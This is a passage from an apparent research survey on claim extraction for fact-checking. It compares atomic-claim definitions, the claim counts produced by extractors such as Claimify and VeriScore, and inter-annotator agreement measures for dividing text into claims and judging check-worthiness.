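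*Localizing Factual Inconsistencies in Attributable Text Generation* (Cattan, Roit and colleagues, 2024) makes the best case for a canonical unit. The paper is about checking whether a source supports a generated text, and one example is a news summary saying that a man "died of measles". The news article confirmed that the man had died and that he had measles, but the cause of death was still unknown. If a checker treats "the man died of measles" as a single fact and marks it as unsupported, nobody can tell whether the death or its cause is the problem. Splitting the claim into the death and its cause removes the doubt.

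Cattan and colleagues therefore allow only one relation per unit, between a predicate (usually a verb) and one of its arguments, such as who did something or when. They write each unit as a question and answer, such as "Who died? A man". The sentence's grammar determines the units, so nobody has to judge whether a claim is small enough. Readers can understand the units without training in formal semantics. The researchers' texts yielded 6.3 units per sentence, compared with 4.1 claims using FActScore's approach. For 27 percent of predicates, the source supported some units but not others, so the finer division was informative.

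A parser, a program that analyses sentence structure, divided the text into these units, and trained crowd workers then labelled each unit as supported or unsupported. Their agreement was good, with a Fleiss' kappa (a chance-corrected measure for more than two annotators) between 0.67 and 0.78. This shows that people can judge the units consistently, but it does not show whether they would divide a text into the same units.

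A parser at least makes the division repeatable, but it also makes mistakes. Measured against human annotations, its F1 was about 0.76 for verbs and 0.72 for nouns that describe events. For the summary about measles, it produced a question about when someone was examined and gave a purpose as the answer.

### Objections to a canonical unit

Wanner and colleagues partly answer the question of where to stop splitting. They do not treat existence as a property, so they would not extract "California exists". But their hand-made examples include "She has work" and "He has a career", which are hardly more useful to a checker.

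Their examples also show that the theory allows more than one decomposition. For Hitchcock's death in Bel-Air, California, they wrote two claims about the place: that he died in Bel-Air and that Bel-Air is in California. For the actor Song Kang-ho's birth in Gongju, South Korea, they wrote three: that he was born in Gongju, that he was born in South Korea, and that Gongju is in South Korea. The two lists convey the same kind of information, yet one team applying one theory divided it differently. Separate teams are therefore unlikely to produce identical lists.

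A more technical difficulty is that the formula's units lose their connection when they become separate claims. Cattan and colleagues use the sentence "Mary bought a book yesterday and gave it to John with a smile". In the formula, a single event variable shows that the recipient and the smile belong to the same act of giving. The separate claims that Mary gave John a book and that Mary gave a book with a smile don't show this. Both would be true if she frowned when giving John his book and smiled when giving one to somebody else. ∃e [A(e) ∧ B(e)] entails ∃e A(e) ∧ ∃e B(e), but not the other way round.

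This does no harm for Hitchcock, because a person dies only once and "Hitchcock's death" can refer to just one event. When an event can happen more than once, a claim has to describe it in enough detail to identify it, as in "Mary smiled when she gave John the book". That claim contains more than one relation, so it is no longer atomic. Even an exact definition of the smallest unit therefore doesn't remove the conflict between making claims stand alone and keeping them short. Cattan and colleagues largely avoid this conflict because their annotators see the whole text and all the questions about a verb together, but a reference set of stand-alone claims can't rely on that context.

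Ambiguity is a further obstacle, since a theory of atomic facts can only decompose one reading of a sentence at a time. The phrase about Ryo Taniguchi has one canonical decomposition if he announced the project and another if he created it. Schmidt and colleagues consider logical atomism and neo-Davidsonian semantics infeasible in practice because language is ambiguous and the annotation would take too much work. The concern about work seems justified, at least for annotators without a parser, since a single sentence can produce fifteen claims.

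Even if people agreed on the smallest unit, it might not be the one they need. Gunjal and Durrett argue that fully atomic facts are wrong for fact-checking because they lose the context that identifies people and events. Metropolitansky and Larson cite earlier studies in which finer claims did not consistently improve fact-checking.

A canonical unit is probably best understood as a convention. Annotators of a dataset can use it to decide where to divide sentences, and users of the dataset can use it to know what to expect, but it doesn't establish how many claims a sentence really contains. How closely annotators can agree under a convention has to be measured. Schmidt and colleagues found large differences between annotators despite detailed guidelines, whereas for *VISTA* (2025), which concerns fact-checking in dialogue, annotators who edited machine-made claims largely agreed.

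### How much the number of claims varies

Metropolitansky and Larson ran four extractors, all using GPT-4o, on the same 6,490 sentences from 396 Microsoft Copilot answers. Claimify and VeriScore look for verifiable content and can skip a sentence that has none. SAFE, which builds on FActScore's prompt, and DnD have no instructions for such sentences.

| | VeriScore | Claimify | SAFE | DnD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
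| Valid claims | 7,420 | 12,406 | 22,786 | 27,717 |
| Sentences with at least one claim | 40.4% | 58.3% | 98.7% | 96.5% |
| Claims per sentence, where there are any | 2.85 | 3.31 | 3.78 | 4.64 |
| Entailed claims from sentences that annotators judged factual | 7,158 | 11,350 | 15,020 | 16,263 |

The first row excludes fragments, questions and other invalid statements, along with any claims drawn from invalid sentences. These exclusions removed only about 4 percent of claims, so they do not explain why DnD produced 3.7 times as many claims as VeriScore. That difference comes more from which sentences were selected than from how finely they were split, because DnD extracted claims from 2.4 times as many sentences and wrote 1.6 times as many claims for each. Selection also accounts for most of the gap between SAFE and Claimify. SAFE extracted claims from 1.7 times as many sentences but wrote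 only 1.1 times as many claims for each.

Some of this variation comes from extraction errors. Human annotators found a factual claim in only 63 percent of the sentences they labelled, far fewer than SAFE or DnD did, and about 11 percent of DnD's claims did not follow from the source. The last row of the table excludes both kinds of error, which reduces the ratio of DnD's claims to VeriScore's from 3.7 to 2.3. Some of the remaining difference arises because VeriScore skipped about a third of the sentences that annotators considered factual. Allowing for that, DnD wrote roughly one and a half times as many claims per sentence as VeriScore.

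Wanner and colleagues measured the effect of splitting alone more cleanly. They used one language model with several prompts to split the same chatbot-written biographies into claims, with no selection step. A prompt from WiCE, a dataset of Wikipedia claims, produced an average of 20.2 claims per biography, and their own prompt produced 43.5. The source sentences supported nearly all of these claims, an average of 20.0 and 42.3 per biography. If the shorter lists served as the reference and each reference claim could match only one extracted claim, the precision of the longer lists could not exceed 0.47.

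## Agreement between annotators on where claims begin and end

How closely annotators agree on dividing a text into claims affects how to read an extractor's score. If two careful annotators share only half of their claims, an extractor that shares half of its claims with one of them may be doing as well as a person. Published findings on this agreement range from "highly variable" to scores above 0.9, but the studies used different measures and gave annotators different tasks.

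### Why kappa does not fit

Cohen's kappa and similar coefficients need a fixed list of items that every annotator labels. Annotators who grade existing claims work from such a list. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, three annotators graded claims written by models and reached a Fleiss' kappa of between 0.5 and 0.88 on five quality criteria. When annotators divide a text into claims themselves, they have no fixed list, because each annotator decides what the items are.

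Suppose annotator A wrote the three claims in the human reference set for the Mother Teresa sentence, and annotator B wrote the five in the fine set. Suppose also that two claims match only if they mean the same thing. Both wrote that she lived in Ireland and that she lived most of her life in India. The other claims, one from A and three from B, have no match.

| | B wrote the claim | B did not |
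|---|---|---|
| A wrote the claim | a = 2 | b = 1 |
| A did not | c = 3 | d = ? |

The unknown number, d, counts the claims that neither annotator wrote, known as true negatives. It has no definite value, because a sentence entails any number of trivial claims. Kappa depends on it all the same:

kappa = 2(ad − bc) ÷ [(a + b)(b + d) + (a + c)(c + d)]

Kappa is −0.33 if d is 0, 0.35 if d is 10, and 0.50 if d is 1,000. As d grows without limit, kappa approaches 2a ÷ (2a + b + c), which is the formula for F1. When there are far more possible claims than anyone writes down, kappa is therefore close to F1. Correcting for chance then makes no difference, because two people picking claims at random would hardly ever pick the same one. Nilizadeh, Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Claim-Level Discourse Representations for Dense Health Narratives*, give the lack of true negatives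 as their reason for not using chance-corrected coefficients when annotators extract and divide statements.

This reasoning assumes that annotators write their claims from scratch. Two people who start from the same draft can agree on nearly every claim without reading the text, and F1 does not correct for this.

### Measures for freely divided text

Pairwise F1 treats one annotator's list as the extracted set and the other's as the reference. Swapping the annotators exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 the same. For A and B above, F1 is 2 × 2 ÷ (3 + 5), or 0.50. With three or more annotators, researchers average F1 over all pairs.

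Jaccard overlap divides the number of shared claims by the number of distinct claims across both lists. For A and B it is 2 ÷ (2 + 1 + 3), or 0.33. Jaccard equals F1 ÷ (2 − F1), so the two measures carry the same information, but Jaccard is lower unless agreement is perfect or absent. For example, a Jaccard of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.86 describe the same amount of agreement.

Both measures depend on the matching rule. If the rule also accepts "lived in Macedonia" as a match for "lived in Macedonia for eighteen years", A and B share three claims, which raises their F1 to 0.75 and their Jaccard to 0.60. Differences in granularity limit both measures, as they limit precision. If each claim can match only one other claim and one annotator writes twice as many claims as the other, F1 cannot exceed 0.67 and Jaccard cannot exceed 0.50.

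A simpler measure is how often annotators write the same number of claims. It needs no matching rule, and it can be corrected for chance because the sentences form a fixed list. But annotators can write the same number of claims and still divide a sentence differently, as the two different sets of two claims for the Mother Teresa sentence show.

Krippendorff's unitizing alpha and the gamma coefficient that Mathet, Widlöcher and Métivier introduced in 2015 both treat the text as a continuum, a line of words on which annotators can mark segments anywhere. Like kappa, they correct for chance, but they use the size of each disagreement instead of a count of matching labels.

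For unitizing alpha, disagreement grows with the distance between the boundaries of overlapping segments and with the length of any segment that lies where the other annotator marked nothing. Gamma first pairs up the annotators' segments in the way that gives the least total disagreement. A pair adds more disagreement the further apart its boundaries are, and a segment without a partner adds a fixed amount. To estimate the disagreement expected by chance, gamma repeats the calculation on random rearrangements of the annotators' segments. It also allows one annotator's segments to overlap, which the original unitizing alpha does not.

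These coefficients are better suited to selecting passages than to writing claims. A claim is usually a rewritten sentence, and its source words may be scattered. In the claim that Mother Teresa lived in Ireland, the subject comes from the start of the sentence and the place from the middle. The claims about where she lived in Macedonia and how long she stayed there share most of their source words. Annotators could mark the source words of every claim, but two of them might mark the same words and still write different claims. The five studies below all report simpler measures.

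### Low and variable agreement

Schmidt and colleagues wrote lists of atomic facts for 13 German administrative documents from the public-service platform service-bw. They revised their guidelines several times, and these covered pronouns, conditionals and conjunctions. Two people independently annotated three of the documents. The team also gave the guidelines to seven language models, which annotated 800 documents. To compare two lists, the team used a program to pair their facts by similarity of meaning, then calculated the Jaccard overlap.

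Agreement remained "highly variable" for pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs. Annotators differed most in granularity, especially in how finely they split conjunctions and conditionals. They also differed over whether to repeat a condition or a name in every fact that depended on it. Models sometimes merged separate facts or dropped conditions.

Schmidt and colleagues attribute this disagreement to underspecified guidelines rather than noise. That is plausible, since the differences clustered around identifiable choices. But the human evidence comes from one pair of annotators and three documents, and the text gives no average score. Another pair might have agreed more, or the three documents might have been unusually hard to divide. The study shows that several rounds of guideline revision do not guarantee agreement, but it does not show that people generally disagree.

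A larger sample comes from *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (Goldin, Wigderson and colleagues, 2025), in which three linguists annotated the same 100 Hebrew sentences from the Israeli parliament. They labelled features such as check-worthiness, the speaker's confidence and the precision of any numbers. When a sentence contained several claims, they gave each claim its own set of labels, so they had to decide how many claims there were. All three agreed on the set of claims in 65 of the 100 sentences.

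Agreement was easy on most of the 65 sentences, because 56 of them contained only one claim. The annotators agreed on how to divide a sentence into several claims in just nine cases. If they disagreed over the number of claims in each of the other 35 sentences, then at least one annotator found several claims in 44 sentences (those 35 plus the nine), and all three agreed on the division in about 20 percent of them.

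Requiring three annotators to agree is stricter than comparing them in pairs. When the three do not all agree, at most one of the three pairs can still match. The average agreement between pairs was therefore between 65 and 77 percent for all 100 sentences. For the 44 harder sentences, it was between 20 and 47 percent, so two linguists disagreed, on average, about the claims in more than half of them.

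### High agreement

In *VISTA*, a study of fact-checking in dialogue, three linguistics undergraduates reviewed the claims into which DeepSeek-V3 had divided 227 turns from 140 conversations. They could accept, edit or delete these claims and add new ones. They then labelled each claim according to whether a supporting document confirmed it. Before they settled their differences, their agreement was a mean pairwise F1 of 0.86 and a mean Jaccard of 0.75. The final set had 888 claims.

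The three pairs of annotators had F1 scores of 0.91, 0.85 and 0.81, so one annotator disagreed with the other two more often than they disagreed with each other. *VISTA* concludes that its procedure gives "stable and reproducible claim sets". As with *Factcheck-Bench*, the scores support this conclusion only for people who edit the same draft.

Nilizadeh and colleagues studied 60 short YouTube videos about testosterone replacement, collagen supplements, intermittent fasting and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Working by hand, two annotators with backgrounds in language processing picked out the relevant statements in each transcript, divided them into atomic claims, and then reconciled their differences. The last row of the table below is calculated from the numbers of statements and claims in the finished dataset.

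| | Weight-loss drugs | Testosterone | Collagen | Fasting | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selecting statements (F1) | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Dividing statements (raw agreement) | 0.89 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Claims per statement | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

The paper describes the second row as agreement on claim boundaries but does not give a formula for it. Raw agreement is calculated over a list of items, which here could be statements that both annotators divided, individual claims, or something else. An agreement of 0.92 is high under any of these readings, but it isn't strictly comparable with *VISTA*'s F1.

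The third study with high agreement defines a claim more rigidly. In *Towards Full-Text Scholarly Argument Mining using Entity-Anchored Claim Extraction*, Verma, Lüking and colleagues (2026) asked annotators to find claims in research papers on sentiment analysis. The study used only sentences that mention a scientific entity, such as a dataset, method or task. Annotators decided whether a sentence contained a claim and, if so, wrote each claim as a subject, a predicate and an object, choosing the predicate from 13 options, including "outperforms", "requires" and "other".

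Four specialists in computational linguistics annotated the same 60 sentences after a pilot on seven papers. They wrote the same number of claims in 93 percent of shared cases. Agreement on the claims' content was lower, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.64 for subjects, 0.65 for objects and 0.46 for predicates. These estimates are imprecise; the 95 percent confidence interval for predicates, for example, runs from 0.23 to 0.66.

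Agreement on predicates was low mostly because annotators differed on how to label a relation. In 56 percent of the predicate disagreements, at least one annotator chose "other". For a sentence stating that one kind of information "complements well" another, one annotator chose "other", a second chose "is suited for" and a third chose "is comparable to". All three could still have divided the sentence in the same way.

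The disagreements over subjects bear more directly on how annotators divided the text into claims. Annotators differed over whether the subject of a claim was the model PBAN alone or PBAN with two named components. They also interpreted complicated sentences with several claims differently. Two annotators can therefore write the same number of claims but disagree about what the claims are, so the 93 percent figure is an upper limit on how often they divided the text the same way.

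### How far drafts explain the difference

Drafts are the obvious explanation for *VISTA*'s high scores, because people tend to stay close to a proposed answer, an effect known as anchoring. Suppose a draft has 100 claims and two annotators each replace seven of them, choosing independently. On average, about 86 of the original claims remain in both lists (0.93 × 0.93 × 100). If none of the replacements match, F1 is about 0.86, which is *VISTA*'s average, even though the annotators agree no more than chance about which claims need changing.

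*VISTA*'s annotators may have kept the claims because they were good. Researchers can test this by calculating kappa for the decision to keep or change each claim, since a draft provides the fixed list that free division lacks. In the example above, kappa would be about 0. If *VISTA*'s annotators had mostly changed the same claims, it would be well above 0, and the high F1 would reflect shared judgement.

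The annotators also had little time to reconsider the draft. They finished in under seven hours, less than half a minute for each of the 888 claims in the final set. In that time they had to read the conversation and the document, check the division into claims and choose a label. They received a fixed payment, so they earned nothing more for extra editing.

Evidence from a related task suggests that people agree less about what a list of claims leaves out than about what it contains. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), which measures the diversity of information in language models' answers, had two annotators read short passages alongside machine-made lists of claims. Their ratings of the claims' quality correlated at 0.74, but their counts of missing claims correlated at only 0.58. The second figure may still overstate their agreement, because the annotators gave only a number and could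 have had different claims in mind when their counts matched. The correlation would also have been perfect if one annotator had always counted two more missing claims than the other.

Annotators can still disagree when they start from a shared draft. In *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), two annotators refined facts that Gemini 3 Pro had drafted. They spent an average of 36 seconds per sentence refining the facts and another 48 seconds reaching consensus. Some of that discussion may have been about the video and audio timestamps they also had to assign.

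Drafts cannot be the only reason for high agreement, because Verma and colleagues and Nilizadeh and colleagues both report scores above 0.9 and describe no draft for their human annotators. None of the five studies compared annotators who edited drafts with annotators who worked from scratch on the same texts, so the size of the drafts' effect on agreement is unknown.

### Training, simple sentences and earlier decisions

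Shared training might also raise agreement, though no study compared trained and untrained annotators. *VISTA*'s annotators labelled seven examples jointly in a one-hour session and watched a 15-minute video, while Verma and colleagues ran their pilot. Schmidt and colleagues' repeated revisions show that work on guidelines is not enough to secure agreement. Training may work partly by teaching habits that never enter the written rules, in which case a new team given only the same guidelines would agree less. When Verma and colleagues measured agreement on whether a sentence contains a claim, they guarded against a related problem by leaving out the annotator who had worked on the guidelines. The other three reached an alpha of 0.80.

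The effect of simple sentences has better support because Goldin and colleagues' results allow a comparison within one study. The same three people, using the same scheme, agreed on many sentences with one claim but on few with several. Schmidt and colleagues' official documents probably contained many hard cases, since such texts often list conditions and exceptions. The statements in the health videos and Verma and colleagues' claim-bearing sentences both averaged only 1.8 claims, so many of them probably needed no division.

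The parliamentary comparison is somewhat circular, because a sentence counts as having a single claim only if all three annotators agreed that it did. If two found one claim and the third found two, the sentence counts as a disagreement, however simple it looks. Sorting sentences beforehand by length or number of verbs would avoid this. *VISTA* also fits this explanation poorly, because its turns averaged 3.9 claims and agreement was still high. The drafts may have compensated for the greater difficulty.

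Some high scores also exclude disagreements from an earlier stage. For the weight-loss videos, the F1 for selecting statements was 0.78, but agreement on dividing them was 0.89. If the second score had included claims from statements that only one annotator selected, it would probably have been closer to 0.78, because those claims have no possible match. Nilizadeh and colleagues therefore probably measured division only on statements that both annotators had, either because both had selected them or because they had already reconciled their selections. Multiplying the two scores gives a rough estimate of 0.69 for the whole process. The same calculation gives between 0.87 and 0.93 for the other three topics, so the exclusion matters much more for weight loss.

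Verma and colleagues' 93 percent also seems to cover only sentences in which both annotators found a claim. Claims appeared in 23 of the 60 shared sentences (38 percent), so the figure is based on few cases. If "shared cases" instead means all 60 sentences, the many sentences with no claims would make it even easier to agree on the count.

*A Decomposition-Based Approach for Evaluating and Analyzing Inter-Annotator Disagreement* (2022) examines a task other than claim extraction, the labelling of narrative elements in two stages. In one version of the analysis, kappa rose from 0.70 in the first stage to 0.83 in the second, but the second score covers only the cases where annotators had agreed in the first.

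### Strict and lenient measures

The studies also set different standards for agreement. Goldin and colleagues required three people to have identical sets of claims for a sentence. *VISTA*'s F1 gives partial credit, so two annotators who share four claims and differ on a fifth still score 0.80 for that turn. Verma and colleagues, who reported 93 percent agreement, required only equal numbers of claims.

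| Study | Texts compared | Starting point | Standard for agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schmidt and colleagues | 3 documents, 2 people | Full text | Jaccard, by similarity | "Highly variable" |
| Goldin and colleagues | 100 sentences, 3 people | Sentence | Same set for all three | 65% |
| *VISTA* | 227 turns, 3 people | Model's draft | Pairwise F1 | 0.86 |
| Nilizadeh and colleagues | 60 videos, 2 people | Statements selected earlier | Raw agreement | 0.92 |
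| Verma and colleagues | 60 sentences, 4 people | Sentences with scientific entities | Same number of claims | 93% |

Agreement is lower when annotators' whole lists must be identical than when claims are matched one by one. If each claim in *VISTA* had an 86 percent chance of a match, independently of the others, two annotators would have identical lists for only about 55 percent of turns with four claims (0.86⁴). The true share is probably higher, because disagreements tend to cluster in difficult turns. Even so, *VISTA*'s 0.86 and the parliamentary study's 65 percent may be much closer than they look. The two studies are still not directly comparable, because the parliamentary annotators had no draft and their sentences contained fewer claims.

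A strict rule for matching claims can make it look as if giving annotators a draft to edit improves their agreement on how to divide claims, when it has only made their wording more uniform. When comparing labels, *VISTA* treated two claims as identical if their wording was the same or if a similarity score exceeded 0.9. Annotators who edited a draft would often keep its exact wording and pass this test easily. Annotators who wrote the same claims from scratch would phrase them differently, so some of their claims might fail.

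### When agreement is low

The evidence supports the conclusion that agreement is low when annotators have to divide sentences containing several facts, with no draft to work from and no fixed form for a claim. The nine agreed divisions in the parliamentary study are the clearest evidence for this, and Schmidt and colleagues' results also support it. The evidence does not show that people generally disagree about how to divide a text. Studies with high scores had usually narrowed the annotators' choices beforehand, for example with a model's draft, an agreed selection of statements or a template with one subject and one predicate.

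These studies cannot show which of those aids matters most, because they differ in their texts, annotators, instructions and measures. An experiment could separate the effects by giving the same trained annotators both simple and complicated sentences, providing drafts for a random half of each kind, and scoring all the lists with one matching rule. Until someone runs it, a human agreement score is a fair benchmark for an extractor only if the people and the extractor worked under similar conditions. *VISTA*'s 0.86 measures how closely people agree after editing one model's claims, so it is probably too high a target for an extractor that has to divide the text unaided.

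## Agreement between annotators on which claims are worth extracting

Two annotators who divide every sentence in the same way can still produce different reference sets, because one may extract claims from a sentence that the other skips. How often this happens depends partly on the question they are asked. Some researchers ask annotators whether a statement is verifiable, and others ask whether it is check-worthy. The difference in agreement between the two questions is smaller than one might expect, given that check-worthiness is more subjective, and training seems to matter at least as much as the question.

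### Public interest as the test

ClaimBuster, a system for finding claims in US presidential debates, shaped much of the later work on check-worthiness. Journalists, students and professors labelled sentences as non-factual, factual but unimportant, or check-worthy, judging whether the general public would want to know if each sentence was true. *Towards Automated Factchecking* (Konstantinovskiy, Price and colleagues, 2018) reports that ClaimBuster's developers kept the annotations that matched their own, so these labels are poor evidence of how often people agree.

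The CheckThat! labs, a series of research competitions, later produced check-worthiness datasets in several languages and for several kinds of text. The criteria for check-worthiness also multiplied, and Metropolitansky and Larson list public interest, potential harm and relevance to a topic such as the environment. These criteria can conflict, since a false claim about a rare drug interaction may interest few people but still harm someone.

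Annotators' backgrounds may also affect what they find important. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues cite a 2018 master's thesis by Vigdis Hanto and Mats Tostrup, in which volunteers trained in the natural sciences agreed with each other more about check-worthiness than those trained in the humanities or medicine did. This suggests that a reference set from one profession may not represent the general public, though higher agreement doesn't make the scientists' labels better.

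In the parliamentary study, Goldin and colleagues used nearly the same three classes as ClaimBuster. The average kappa for pairs of annotators was 0.58, and all three linguists chose the same label for 37 (57 percent) of the 65 sentences for which they had already agreed on the set of claims. They therefore agreed on both the claims and their check-worthiness in only 37 of the original 100 sentences.

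In *When Hate Meets Facts*, Ocampo, Caselli and Ceolin (2026) studied claims from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. They fixed the list of 1,615 claims beforehand, so differences in how annotators divide text could not affect agreement. Three experts labelled every claim with ClaimBuster's classes. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.54, and the experts were unanimous on 52 percent of the claims. Merging the two classes that were not check-worthy raised alpha only to 0.57, so the experts agreed little better on whether a claim was check-worthy than on the full set of labels. Ocampo and colleagues also measured a kappa of 0.48 between one of their language models and a human annotator, which they describe as comparable to human agreement in the 2021 CheckThat! lab.

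### Labelling only what is checkable

Konstantinovskiy and colleagues, working with the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, tried to avoid asking annotators to judge importance. They wanted labels that would identify every checkable statement and leave editors to decide which ones mattered. They argued that importance changes with events, as it did for claims about the EU after the 2016 referendum.

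Full Fact's definition from the 2015 general election, "an assertion about the world that can be checked", proved too loose. An early version of the new guidelines distinguished explicit, implicit and trivial claims, but annotators might disagree for political reasons about what was trivial. For example, some could see "The NHS is there for everyone" as a truism and others as a claim about the law.

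The final guidelines had seven categories:

1. Personal experience, such as "I can't save for a deposit"
2. Quantities in the past or present
3. Correlation or causation
4. Current laws or rules
5. Predictions
6. Other types of claim
7. Not a claim

Eighty volunteers, who had responded to Full Fact's newsletter, labelled 6,304 sentences from the subtitles of British political television programmes. They produced 28,100 annotations, about 4.5 per sentence. Their agreement on the seven categories, measured by alpha, was 0.46.

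The team then tried two ways of reducing the categories to "claim" and "non-claim". The last row of the table is calculated from the team's counts of disagreements between each pair of categories, which total 1,718.

| | First mapping | Second mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | Quantities | Quantities, causation, laws, predictions |
| Non-claims | Causation, laws, other claims, not a claim | Personal experience, other claims, not a claim |
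| Omitted | Personal experience, predictions | None |
| Alpha | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| Disagreements that remain | 189 | 752 |

The first mapping nearly reduces the task to checking whether a sentence contains a number, which is easy. It also drops two categories, along with every disagreement that involved them. The team's example of a causal claim, "Tetanus vaccine causes infertility", becomes a non-claim, although fact-checkers would want to find it. Konstantinovskiy and colleagues chose the second mapping despite its lower alpha, because it kept all seven categories in the data and fact-checkers had told them that recall was important.

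Both mappings hide the largest source of disagreement. In 668 of the 1,718 cases, one annotator chose "other type of claim" and another chose "not a claim". The two labels are opposite answers to whether the sentence contains a claim, but both mappings merge them.

The "other" category also includes many checkable statements, such as quotations, poll results and voting records. One of the team's examples is "She just lost a parliamentary vote". The team treated such statements as non-claims because annotators disagreed about them and because Full Fact rarely wrote about them. The second reason is a judgement of importance, which the guidelines were meant to exclude.

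### Training annotators on what counts

The labels in Metropolitansky and Larson's study come from a much smaller team with more practice. One author and two colleagues, neither of whom had worked on Claimify, decided which of the 6,490 Copilot sentences contained at least one verifiable factual claim. They first labelled two practice sets of nine answers each, discussing disagreements after each one. Two of the three then independently labelled each of the remaining 378 answers.

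Alpha was 0.44 in the first practice round, 0.54 in the second and 0.72 in the final round. The first value is lower than the 0.54 that Ocampo's team found for check-worthiness, so asking about verifiability doesn't guarantee higher agreement. Practice probably explains much of the improvement, but the practice rounds contained only about 150 sentences each, and their texts may have been harder than those in the final round.

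Annotators also recorded how confident they were. For the 82 percent of sentences on which both had high confidence, alpha was 0.86. If factual sentences were equally common in the rest, alpha for the other 18 percent can be estimated from the overall value:

(0.72 − 0.82 × 0.86) ÷ 0.18 ≈ 0.08

On sentences where at least one annotator was unsure, the two agreed hardly more often than chance. The confidence labels therefore help in interpreting an extractor's errors. Errors on sentences where both annotators were confident are probably real, while errors on the rest may only reflect a difference of opinion.

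Discussion can improve agreement by helping annotators apply a concept they already share. For example, the sentence "Smith's advocacy for renewable energy is crucial in addressing these challenges" looks like an opinion, but it also conveys that Smith advocates for renewable energy. Annotators who miss this at first will probably accept it once a colleague points it out.

Discussion can also create a convention, where annotators agree to treat a doubtful case the same way although another decision would be equally reasonable. Some rules in the Claimify guidelines are such conventions. A chatbot's report that its search found no sign of something does not count as factual, even though someone could repeat the search. A general introduction, such as the statement that climate change has had several significant economic effects, usually does not count either. But a vague statement that John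 Smith was instrumental in numerous renewable energy initiatives does count, because it conveys that he was involved in them.

Researchers could distinguish the two effects by giving two teams the same definition, training each team separately and comparing their labels. Annotators from different teams should agree about as often as teammates do if training mainly uncovers a shared concept, and clearly less often if it mainly creates conventions. None of these studies included such a test.

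The indirect evidence is mixed. Metropolitansky and Larson took their definition of a factual claim from *AFaCTA*, but when they gave a model AFaCTA's prompts, it labeled 40 percent of the sentences their annotators had rejected as containing factual content. This suggests that the definition leaves many cases open. But some of the difference may be model error, and the prompts included only one sentence of context on either side, while the annotators could read the whole answer.

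Goldin and colleagues gave GPT-4o written definitions of their three labels, but its average kappa with the annotators was only 0.28. A Hebrew model trained on several thousand of their labelled sentences reached 0.63 with the annotators' majority label. The trained model may have learned conventions that the definitions left out, though it was also better adapted to parliamentary Hebrew. Written instructions worked better for Majer and Šnajder (2024), who, according to Ocampo and colleagues, prompted language models to detect check-worthy claims in several datasets and matched trained models on most of them.

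Both effects probably influence the Claimify labels, so anyone who uses the labels also needs to know the annotators' rules. For example, a developer who doesn't know the rule about introductions could see an extractor treat them differently and mistake this for a failure to recognise facts.

### Importance for a particular purpose

Annotators might disagree about check-worthiness because they have to guess what the public cares about. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026) used a more definite standard by asking annotators how important each claim in a chatbot's answer was to the user's question. If the question is whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the claim that it generally is free is "main", a claim that the hospital may charge for treatment is "sub", and a claim about the colour of fire engines is irrelevant.

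Three professional annotators labelled 1,913 claims in this way, and a majority vote settled most differences. Two more people then relabelled a sample of 50 claims, and both agreed with the original label on 48 of them (96 percent). This figure is not corrected for chance, but the high agreement is unlikely to be due to one label being much more common than the others. If the sample had the same mix of labels as the full dataset (65 percent "sub", 25 percent "main" and 9 percent irrelevant), three people labelling at random in those proportions would all agree on only about 30 percent of claims.

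With 50 claims, the true rate could plausibly be as low as 87 percent. The original label was usually a majority decision, which removes some individual mistakes and so may have raised agreement. Still, agreement was far higher than in the studies of check-worthiness.

A definite purpose does not always improve agreement this much. For *CLAIMCHECK* (2025), a dataset about peer review, Ou, Walden and colleagues had annotators identify which claims in a scientific paper a reviewer's criticism disputed. Five annotators, all researchers or doctoral students in AI, did this for the same five pairs of papers and reviews. They saw the same criticisms and chose mostly from a list of claims that GPT-4o had extracted from the paper. Even so, their average pairwise F1 was only 0.46 when similar wording earned partial credit, and 0.29 when the claims had to be identical.

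The lower figure is easier to interpret, because the higher one can give partial credit to different claims in the same paper that share much of their wording. The lower figure means that, of the distinct claims a pair of annotators chose, both chose only about one in six.

Raw agreement and F1 are not directly comparable. Suppose a paper has 50 candidate claims and two annotators each choose two, with one in common. Their F1 is 0.50, but they agree on 48 of the 50 claims, or 96 percent. This difference in measurement does not explain the contrast between the two studies, however. About a quarter of the claims in Niwa and colleagues' dataset were "main" claims. If the sample of 50 had the same proportion, pairwise F1 for that label would have been about 0.9 even if both disagreements had involved it.

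The difficulty of the judgements is a better explanation. It is usually easy to see whether a claim answers a short question. But a reviewer who writes that a method is not new may be disputing several statements in the paper, and Ou and colleagues asked for only the claims that the criticism disputed most directly. Papers also tend to repeat their main results, so two annotators may have understood a criticism the same way but chosen different versions of the claim.

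For claim extraction, this suggests that a reference set of important claims should state what the claims are important for, and that researchers should measure agreement even when the purpose seems clear.

### How selection affects an extractor's score

Metropolitansky and Larson used their sentence labels to score the four extractors described earlier and two systems that only classify sentences, AFaCTA and Factcheck-GPT. An extractor received credit for a factual sentence if it returned any claim from it, so the scores measure selection, not the quality of the claims. The last row, calculated for comparison, shows an imaginary extractor that returns a claim from every sentence.

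| | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | Accuracy (%) | F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 93.2 | 93.9 | 91.8 | 93.5 |
| Factcheck-GPT | 79.0 | 96.1 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| AFaCTA | 79.9 | 94.5 | 81.6 | 86.6 |
| VeriScore | 98.2 | 67.8 | 79.0 | 80.2 |
| SAFE | 64.3 | 99.5 | 65.0 | 78.2 |
| DnD | 63.5 | 99.6 | 63.7 | 77.5 |
| A claim from every sentence | 63.0 | 100.0 | 63.0 | 77.3 |

VeriScore and DnD have similar F1 scores, but VeriScore skips many factual sentences, while DnD extracts claims from nearly all the sentences the annotators rejected. DnD's score is almost the same as the imaginary extractor's.

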